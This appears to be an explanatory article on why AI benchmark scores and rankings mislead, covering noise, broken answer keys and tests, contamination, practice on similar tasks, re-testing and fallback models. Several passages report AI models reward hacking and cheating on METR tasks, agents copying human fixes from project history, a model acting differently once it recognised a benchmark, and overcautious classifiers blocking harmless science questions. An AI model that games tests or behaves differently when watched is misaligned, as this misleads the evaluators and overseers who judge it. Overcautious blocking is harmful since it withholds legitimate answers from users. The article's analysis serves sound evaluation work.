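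Suppose A leads B by 5 points, with a margin of 3 points for chance, so the true lead is probably between 2 and 8. If the two models also had different memory limits, which could have helped either of them by up to 2 points, the range widens to between 0 and 10. The 2 points are added in full because a memory limit affects every run in the same way, so its effect does not shrink with more runs. Independent random errors are combined by adding their squares because they partly cancel.

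Some differences in test conditions average out over repeated runs. Anthropic noticed, though it did not formally measure, that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its models responded more slowly at busy times. It recommends running tests at several times and on several days.

It can be hard to tell whether chance or the setup changed a ranking. When Datacurve revised DeepSWE in June, it kept the tasks but changed how agents submit their code, moved the grading to a clean container and removed some unreliable tests. The order at the top stayed the same, but GPT-5.4 at "xhigh" effort, which had led GPT-5.5 at "medium" by 56% to 48%, now trailed it by 52% to 54%.

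Reported standard errors often leave out such influences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites researcher Solomon Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. The real errors would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the reported ones.

Standard errors also cannot correct for a developer who publishes the best of several runs, or an evaluator who tunes the setup for only one model. In the earlier example of 2,000 software tasks, A led only because the evaluator had tuned the setup for it. With 200,000 tasks, the standard error of each score would fall from 1 point to 0.1, and A's lead would be statistically beyond doubt even though B is the better model.

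## Faulty questions, leaked questions and training for the test

Running more tasks makes a score more precise, but it doesn't correct for a wrong answer key, a model that has already seen the answers, or a developer that has trained its model on thousands of similar tasks. Any of these problems can move a score by 10 points or more, but they can change the ranking only if some models gain or lose more than others.

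### Wrong answers in the key

FrontierMath's problems typically take a specialist hours, and sometimes days, to solve, so mistakes are hard to spot. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a second version on June 12, and the change log in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI puts the first version's error rate at 43% for Tiers 1 to 3 (undergraduate to advanced graduate level) and 40% for Tier 4 (research level).

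Errors in the answer key cap the score of a model that answers correctly. If 40% of the official answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem scores 60%. When Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, it rescales scores on the first version so that the highest score possible, given the error rate, counts as 100%. A raw score of 40% on Tiers 1 to 3 becomes 40 / 0.57, or about 70%.

Rescaling multiplies every model's score by the same factor, so it can't change their order. Correcting the problems could have changed it, but apparently scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 88% on the corrected Tier 4, far above the old cap of about 60%.

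Errors that affect all models equally still make a ranking less certain. If 43% of the benchmark is faulty and no model scores on that part, a 10-point lead on the sound problems shrinks to 5.7 points on the full benchmark. There are also fewer sound problems, so luck has more influence on which model leads.

The order can change if one model tends to give the same wrong answers as the key. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, a the share of the other questions that a model answers correctly, and r the share of the faulty questions on which its answer matches the key. Its score is

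(1 − e) × a + e × r

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's questions have a wrong answer key. Model A gets 90% of the other questions right and never matches a wrong key, so it scores 81%. Model B gets 86% of the other questions right but matches half of the wrong keys, so it scores 82.4% and ranks above Model A.

A model might give the same wrong answer as the key because it makes the same natural mistake as the question's writer, such as overlooking a special case, or because it learned the answer from a published copy of the key. The second explanation is less likely for FrontierMath because its problems are mostly private, which may be one reason the correction left its rankings largely intact.

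### Tests that reject correct code

Software benchmarks use tests instead of an answer key, but the tests can be wrong too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it audited. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only the 138 of 500 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found flaws in 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. o3 consistently solved the 362 unaudited tasks, so their tests probably don't reject all reasonable solutions, but some may be so weak that they accept wrong ones.

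In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require a detail that is missing from the description. One task, from the code-checking tool Pylint, is to improve the handling of type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a working fix fails if its function has any other name. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for features that aren't in the description. The original fix for one SymPy task resolved three reported problems. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. The remaining seven tasks have other faults.

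These flaws can affect the order because not every model fails tasks like the 82. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, has tests that require an `edit_only` parameter, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The source could have been Django's public release notes.

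Such knowledge can put one model ahead of another that is equally good at repairing software. Suppose both solve 376 of the 418 tasks without known flaws. If one also passes 31 of the faulty tasks because it has memorized what the tests require, and the other passes none, they score 81.4% and 75.2% on the full set of 500 tasks.

Newer models may depend on such knowledge even more. Claude Opus 5.5 solved at least 93% of the 391 tasks in Liu and Han's experiment. Unless Liu and Han left out most of the faulty tasks, the model must have passed many that OpenAI's reviewers thought extremely difficult or impossible.

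### Credit without doing the task

A flaw in a task or its scorer can also raise a score if it lets a model get credit without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI gives an example from METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 13 hours at first. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting them.

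A few disqualified successes can have such a large effect because the strongest models' time horizons depend mainly on the few longest tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve that predicts a model's success from the time a human expert needs for each task. The strongest models complete nearly all of the short tasks, so the long ones have the most influence on their estimates. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take a human 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

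The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. R&D World lists the three estimates that METR got by treating the cheating attempts in different ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
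| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol ranks below it under METR's usual rule but would probably rank above it under the other two.

All three treatments have drawbacks. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates the ability of a model that could have completed the task honestly. Discarding the attempts removed the results for several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding flaws in the test. The best remedy is to fix the flaws and rerun the affected tasks, but that takes time, and an evaluator who does it for one model has to do it for the rest.

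Reward hacking is unlikely to raise all scores equally because models differ in how readily they cheat. The effect on published scores also depends on how carefully each evaluator looks for cheating. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning, which outsiders usually can't. If one developer reviews its model's successes and removes the illegitimate ones while a rival publishes the raw total, the more careful developer's model will seem worse than it is. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision.

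### How questions leak

Contamination means that test questions or answers reach a model before or during the test. This usually happens through training data, because developers train models on huge amounts of public text, which may include a benchmark's questions, its solutions or discussions of both. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable because its tasks come from popular open-source projects. A developer could remove every copy of the benchmark from the training data and may still leave in the projects' code and release notes, which contain the fixes.

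Answers can also leak during the test if an agent has internet access or can read a project's later history. In some of Liu and Han's discarded runs, the agents had downloaded the human programmer's fix. But Epoch AI has allowed web access on FrontierMath because the problems are not public and looking up mathematical papers is a legitimate way to solve them.

One way to detect contamination is to compare a model's performance on old questions with its performance on new ones of equal difficulty. A model that does much worse on the new questions has probably seen some of the old ones. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points to LiveCodeBench, which records when each of its programming problems appeared, so an evaluator can limit a test to problems published after the model's training data ended. It is hard to make sure that the old and new problems are equally difficult,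 and a model would also do worse on the new ones if they were harder.

Ganhotra also cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Models did 32% to 62.5% better on the questions most similar to their training data than on the least similar. Contamination may explain much of this gap, but questions that resemble a lot of public code may also be easier for other reasons.

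An evaluator can make a similar comparison with questions that only some developers have seen. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has access to part of it, including 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used for testing. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 in at least one of two runs. It solved five of the 20 problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI (25%) and three of the other 28 (11%). One would expect the opposite if OpenAI's access had helped the model, but eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage.

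### Asking models to recall the answers

Another way to detect contamination is to check whether a model can give details of a task that are not in the prompt. OpenAI used this method on SWE-bench Verified for its February 2026 report. It gave GPT-5 the identifier, description, human-written fix and tests for each task, then had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, three models from different developers. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could adapt its approach to the replies. Another model judged how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. Where the evidence looked strong, a further judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much.

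All three models could recall parts of the benchmark:

- GPT-5.2 received a fragment of the description of a Django task and produced the exact fix, including the name of the method and the new condition in the code.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had changed. It also quoted a comment from the original code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of another Django task and reproduced details of both the description and the fix.

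This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, because nobody could guess a programmer's comment word for word. It doesn't show which model benefited most. OpenAI published examples rather than the number of tasks each model could recall, and it acknowledges that the three models probably differ considerably in capability. A model may also have learned something useful from a task without being able to recite it, so failing to recall a task doesn't prove that the model never saw it.

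Developers could help by reporting how much of a benchmark appears in their training data, but most don't. In *Position*, a 2025 paper calling for such reports, Zhang et al. examined 30 models. The developers of four had released the training data, so anyone could check for overlap with test questions, and those of another five had published their own overlap figures and methods. The developers of the other 21 had done neither.

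Contamination would leave a ranking unchanged only if all the models gained about equally from it. OpenAI found signs that models which had seen a task were more likely to solve it, partly because they had information about what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to abandon SWE-bench Verified, since contamination can make rivals' models look better. That is possible, but OpenAI also published evidence against its own model, and the recalled text is evidence of contamination whatever the motive.

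### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI no longer believed that further gains would reflect better programming. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. When OpenAI ran the same recall test on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, explains that it also switched its public dashboard to the new benchmark. It tests all models there in a uniform setup.

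OpenAI and Anthropic soon acknowledged doubts about the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, in footnotes, but still published their scores. Ganhotra found that OpenAI, in its April announcement of GPT-5.5, warned beside the SWE-bench Pro score that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic reported that its own checks had flagged some problems in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

In July, five months after recommending SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents investigated them under the supervision of a researcher, who judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

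Many of the faults were the same as in SWE-bench Verified, such as tests that demand unstated details. Others raise scores instead of lowering them, such as weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers found that weak tests were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents found this in 4.1%.

The best model on SWE-bench Pro had scored 80.3%, passing about 587 tasks and failing 144. If 249 tasks are broken, the model must have passed at least 105 of them. Weak tests can account for at most 69 of those passes, so at least 36 came from tasks with some other fault. By the agents' lower count, that minimum is 26. The model may have guessed what the tests required from each project's conventions, or it may have found the human programmer's fix in the project history, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Sun and colleagues' runs.

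Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't check how these faults affected the ranking. With the verdicts, anyone who had the models' task-level results could have removed the broken tasks and ranked the models again. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that includes the results of such reviews and a second score on the tasks that passed them.

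OpenAI now favors benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically for testing AI models. DeepSWE is one such benchmark. Newly written tasks don't have fixes that are already public, but their tests can still be poor, as Anthropic's complaint about DeepSWE suggests.

### Practice without the answers

A developer can also raise a model's score without using the test questions, by training it on similar tasks, much as a student works through practice papers before an exam. This isn't cheating, but a model trained this way can outscore an equally capable one that wasn't.

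Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect on two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Base models have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. From late 2023, developers' technical reports began to mention practices that could prepare base models for benchmarks. For example, Qwen's developers mixed instructions and answers into the main training data, while Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by its effect on benchmark scores.

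Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore compared models from before and after November 2023. To allow for differences in the amount of computation used in training, they fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy, C is its training computation, and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. Below the threshold c, models do no better than guessing, and above it accuracy rises at rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

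The researchers then trained all of the models on the same practice material. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 examples of mathematical problem solving for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models led by only half a point on each benchmark, and neither lead was statistically significant. The older models had improved much more, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

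Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this explanation on older models only, giving practice to one copy of each. The practiced copies scored higher than the others by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' original lead. When both sets of copies then received the full practice, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

A further experiment helps to separate practice from contamination. Base models are usually scored on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, without showing it a list of options. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Memorized answers should have helped in both formats, so the pattern suggests that the newer models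 had become better at choosing from a list of lettered options. On MMLU, their lead almost vanished when the researchers removed the options.

Practice can also change how model families compare. Before the extra training, Qwen 1.5 clearly outscored Llama 2 when both had used the same amount of training computation, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, models from all three families had similar scores at equal training computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found much the same effect in 36 models that had already been trained to follow instructions.

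### Ranking models after equal practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare preparing models for a benchmark to training at high altitude, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organizers of later games did not try to ban such training, so everyone was free to do it. Similarly, an evaluator who can't stop developers from preparing for a benchmark can give every model the same preparation before the test.

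Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this idea to 61 open models from six families and 24 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover language understanding, common sense, general knowledge, science, mathematics and medicine. For each one, the procedure was as follows:

1. Take the benchmark's official training questions, which are separate from its test questions, and set some aside for validation if the benchmark does not already do so. The selected benchmarks all had at least 1,000 training examples, and the researchers used no more than 50,000.
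2. Train every model on these questions, going through them five times. Repeat this at three learning rates, which control how strongly each example changes the model.
3. Keep the version of each model that does best on the validation questions.
4. Run these versions on the test questions and rank the models by score.

This produced 1,464 specially trained models, one for every combination of model and benchmark. The researchers then compared the rankings from each pair of benchmarks, using a measure called Kendall's τ:

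τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

A value of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 means that they put half of the model pairs in the same order. Without practice, the average was 0.52, so two benchmarks typically put 76% of model pairs in the same order. With practice, the average rose to 0.76, which corresponds to 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

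Agreement rose most for the benchmarks whose rankings had disagreed most. NQ-Open, a test of factual questions without answer options, had an average τ of only 0.23 with the other benchmarks before practice and 0.74 afterwards. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from unequal preparation rather than from models having different strengths.

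The practice itself may have imposed a common order, whatever the models were like before. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models, before any practice, predicted ordinary text written in 2025, after all of them had been released. For base models, the ranking by this measure agreed well with the benchmark rankings after practice, with an average τ of 0.78, so the order after practice reflects something that was already present. The agreement was much weaker for models trained to follow instructions, at 0.51, perhaps because that training improves benchmark scores while making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

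The choice of benchmarks and models may make the method look somewhat better than it is. Zhang and colleagues excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies during training, for instance when more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. The 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so many pairs are easy to rank once both models have learned the task. Launch tables compare models much closer in ability.

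### Practice when there is no training set

Many newer benchmarks have no official training questions, so an evaluator has to find similar ones elsewhere. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained the same small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several sources. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

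Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs only one question with a known answer. First, they train the model on that question by rewarding correct answers, which teaches it the format. They then have the model attempt each of the benchmark's own questions many times and reward it for giving its most common answer. The model never sees the official answers. To check whether training on test questions inflates scores, Wang and Heckel also trained models on one half of MATH-500 and compared their scores on the two halves, which were almost the same.

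They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and models that other researchers had developed from it. In the developers' own reports, the improved versions led the original by 27 points on average. After equal practice, this lead nearly disappeared, and the original beat several of them. Part of the change may be due to different test conditions, because the 27 points come from scores in different papers. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent lead. Its developers had trained it on the output of a stronger model, which seems to have given it more than familiarity with the format.

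### Objections to equal practice

The most practical objection is that users receive the model without this extra training. A company that wants an assistant for use today should care which model performs best today, even if another would overtake it after a week of training. Zhang and colleagues accept this. An earlier abstract of their paper recommended giving models equal training as a default part of benchmarking, but the published version presents it as a complement to ordinary testing. They see it as most useful for people who plan to adapt a model to their own task, since the best model before adaptation may not be the best afterwards.

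The method is also unavailable for most of the models in launch tables. An evaluator can train an open model, but some commercial developers don't easily allow outsiders to train theirs. Zhang and colleagues blame the developers for this, not the method, and hope the method will encourage them to allow such training. For now, nobody outside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can use it to measure how much of the gap between their best models comes from preparation. Equal practice would also be expensive for agent benchmarks, where one attempt can use millions of tokens and there may be no spare tasks to train on.

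A more basic disagreement is whether the effects of practice should count as capability. A model that has practiced thousands of software repairs may be better at repairing its users' software, and removing that advantage would hide a real difference. Similarly, in mathematics, the 600,000 examples that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used for GSM8K may have taught the older models to reason through problems, not just to recognize the format. In that case, the newer models' 19-point lead reflected a real skill, even if the older models could acquire it with little extra training.

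Their MMLU result is harder to defend as a gain in capability, because the lead depended on showing the models a list of options, and few users need a model that is good at picking letters. Changing the format this way is a useful test even when equal practice is impossible, since an evaluator can do it with a closed model. If a lead survives on new tasks in an unfamiliar format, the practice behind it probably taught the model something useful to its users.

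## What independent re-testing finds

If developers' choices inflate their published scores, outsiders who repeat the tests should get lower scores. But outsiders repeat only a small share of tests, and the two main comparisons of published scores have conflicting results.

### Eight developers on GPQA Diamond

The best evidence in the developers' favor comes from Epoch AI, which compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with published ones for eight models released between 2023 and 2025. It chose the strongest model it had tested from each of eight developers.

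| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare, and it found no sign that developers had raised their scores by majority voting. The eight models also rank in the same order in both sets of scores. This agreement is partly luck, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were only 0.3 points apart in Epoch AI's runs.

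However, the comparison could easily have missed a small exaggeration. A difference counted as significant only if it exceeded 1.96 standard errors, which is 3.9 points for Grok 4 and between 4.3 and 6.3 for the other models. Seven of the eight published scores could therefore have been 4 points above Epoch AI's without the difference counting as significant, and many leads in launch tables are smaller than that.

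The developers used the same 198 questions, so Epoch AI could have made the test more sensitive by counting only the variation between runs. It would also have needed to know how much the developers' own scores vary.

Mistral had not published a score for its model, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that Mistral endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across the seven was 1.1 points. If developers' scores were unbiased, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence that their scores run slightly high.

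GPQA Diamond is also easy to repeat, because it needs no harness or tools. Epoch AI warns that the result may not hold for other benchmarks, and results for one model per developer are little evidence about that developer's other models. For example, the table includes Claude Opus 4.1 for Anthropic but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose two scores were ten points apart.

### Agreement across many benchmarks

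The wider collection of results that Reuel and colleagues assembled for *Evaluation Cards* is less reassuring. They group results that share a model, a benchmark (down to the subset of tasks) and a metric. This matching matters because labels can be vague. In their example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 "on MATH" is the accuracy that Artificial Analysis reports for it on MATH-500.

The comparability measure flags a group of two or more reports if their scores differ by more than 5%, and lists any known differences in setup. The collection has 181 groups with results from more than one organization, and 94 of them (51.9%) exceed the threshold. By contrast, all eight gaps in Epoch AI's comparison are below 3 points.

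Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower figure, finding such a divergence in only 7.2% of the model-benchmark pairs that several parties had reported. This is probably because many of those parties used different metrics or subsets of tasks, so no two scores could be compared.

The 51.9% does not measure how often developers exaggerate their scores, because it does not show which organization got the higher score, and both may be outsiders. Some of the 94 disagreements are also probably due to chance, though the collection gives no way to tell how many. Suppose a system solves about half of a benchmark's 100 tasks, and half of the variance in its results comes from run-to-run variation, as Wang found to be typical. Two single runs of that system would then differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time.

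The rest can't be traced to their causes without the test settings, which are mostly missing. The collection has results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The outsiders' entries contain 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers' entries contain none. No entry for an agent benchmark includes the evaluation plan or the limits on the run. The collection may somewhat understate how much developers disclose, because Meta and Google publish some of their settings in separate documents that it may have missed.

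Results that only a developer has reported are also most common on agent benchmarks (15.1%) and general benchmarks (12.5%), and rare on safety benchmarks (0.8%). Outsiders therefore do less checking on agent benchmarks, where the harness, budget and hardware can all change a score.

### How a re-test can go wrong

When a developer and an outside tester report different scores for a model, the outside tester's score may be the misleading one. Outside testers usually have less time to tune the setup and know less about the model, and a faulty host can lower their results without warning.

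The ARC Prize Foundation runs its own tests on hidden tasks from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games, because, it says, self-reported scores differ in their data, prompts and many other respects. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official harness had limited GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. OpenAI turned on two settings of its interface, one that kept the model's earlier reasoning and one that enabled compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

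François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder, he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark, but still rules out harnesses custom-made to solve it. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when developers' models run with different settings, and thinks this is acceptable if the settings and cost are clear.

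The choice of harness has since affected which model ranks first. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi lists verified ARC-AGI-3 scores for Claude Fable 5.2 of 79% in the standard harness, a record, and 97.7% in its provider's harness. OpenAI's Astra scored 98.6% in its own provider's harness. Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness, but Astra leads by 0.9 points when each model uses its provider's harness.

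Outsiders who want to publish on launch day depend on the developer for early access, which may be short. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, the highest at the time, at "high" effort. The testing window was too short to run the model at "max". The model tested early may also differ from the one released. METR tested an early version of the model behind Fable 5.2, and thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* notes that this version was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

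Some models behave differently when they recognize a well-known benchmark, whoever runs it. Andon Labs, which runs the simulated-business benchmark Vending-Bench, found that Fable 5.2 recognized the test and treated customer complaints and supplier failures as possible traps. The model placed small, cautious orders and did poorly. Andon Labs thinks the caution explains part of the result, along with weak negotiation and memory problems.

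### Claude Fable 5 and its substitute

Safeguards caused a more serious problem when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8 answering in its place on sensitive topics. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, screened requests. Anthropic made them overcautious so that it could release the model sooner, and warned that they would catch harmless requests. A science benchmark contains many harmless biology and chemistry questions that the classifiers could catch.

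*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that when Fable 5 did not answer a request, the result depended on how the tester reached the model. Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically. Through the API, the tester got a refusal and could either count it as a failure or turn on a fallback that sent the request to Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so a tester who did not search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with another model's answers.

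Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, which put it in second place at the time. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped to 94th.

The 37.6-point difference between the two scores comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about two fifths of the correct answers behind the 93.18%. Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions, so it answered at most 62.4% itself, and it got at least 89% of those right. This suggests that Fable 5 is strong at science, but the 89% cannot be compared with another model's score on the full test, because the refused questions may have been easier or harder than the rest.

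Four testers dealt with the safeguards in different ways:

| Tester | Treatment of flagged tasks | Result for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Opus 4.8 answered, with one combined score | 64.9 on the Intelligence Index, in first place |
| Vals AI | Two scores, with Opus 4.8's answers and with refusals as failures | 93.18% and 55.56% on GPQA Diamond |
| Agents' Last Exam | Separate scores for tasks with and without Opus 4.8, plus a combined score | 17.6%, 22.8% and 22.0% |
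| ARC Prize Foundation | No verified test, to protect its secret tasks | None |

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release and reports that Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place on about 8% of tasks across the Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, and on 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Fable 5 scored 53% on that exam, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on the questions it took over as on the whole exam, it contributed roughly 4 of the 53 points, and Fable 5 would still have led if its refusals had been counted as failures.

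The effect varied greatly between benchmarks. Opus 4.8 took over on only 2% of the workplace tasks in GDPval-AA, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), compared with at least 38% of the questions on GPQA Diamond. Anthropic's estimate of less than 5% of sessions is an average over ordinary use, so it did not predict the rate on a science test. Vals AI's overall index, which gives little weight to the affected subjects, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures.

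Agents' Last Exam consists of long tasks with verifiable outcomes. Its evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and found that it sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 in the middle of a task. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, it passed 22.8%, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Including the tasks where it switched, the combined score was 22.0%, also below GPT-5.5's 24.0%. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, but this is hard to reconcile with the combined score, which implies that Opus 4.8 helped with only about 15% of tasks.

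The combined score reflects the performance a customer gets with the fallback turned on, and the score that counts refusals as failures reflects the performance without it. Leaving out the flagged tasks comes closest to measuring Fable 5 itself, but the classifiers then determine which tasks count, so a fair comparison has to score rival models on the same tasks. None of these methods measures the underlying model on the full test. Outsiders could have tried to do so with Claude Mythos 5, which shares the underlying model, but Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 to the public.

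Re-tests can also mislead when readers mix them with self-reported scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Vals AI measured 80.52% for Fable 5 with the fallback. That is lower than both Anthropic's own 84.3% and the 83.4% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's harness. A table combining Vals AI's score for Fable 5 with OpenAI's score for GPT-5.5 would therefore rank GPT-5.5 higher, although Fable 5 came first among the models Vals AI tested.

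### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the launch and later restored it. When Fable 5.1 followed in September, the testers kept their different approaches. Artificial Analysis (2026) again published a combined score and reported that substitute models produced about 4% of the output tokens.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) used both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks and again gave two sets of scores. Counting every task that involved a fallback as a failure lowered the Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 85.02% to 79.03%. The difference was greatest on SRE Bench, where 195 of 262 tasks involved a fallback. The score there fell from 22.90% to 10.69%, so more than half of the successes had involved another model.

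The current version, Fable 5.2, has looser safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across its apps. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. Opus 4.8 now answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers the biology ones. With fewer blocks, these substitute models should affect benchmark scores less than before, but the figures come from ordinary use, and the effect on a biology-heavy benchmark could still be large.

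Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the new version first with 65 points and labels the entry "Max, Default Fallback". The label means that the score belongs to a combination of models, but anyone who copies the score into a table under "Fable 5.2" will lose that information. ARC Prize now has verified results for Fable 5.2, which it did not have for Fable 5 at launch.

### Secret questions and secret models

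ARC Prize requires every developer it tests to agree to keep no data. It had not tested Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Anthropic wanted the data to detect attacks spread over many requests, and promised not to train models on it. Even under an agreement to keep no data, the hidden tasks pass through the developer's computers.

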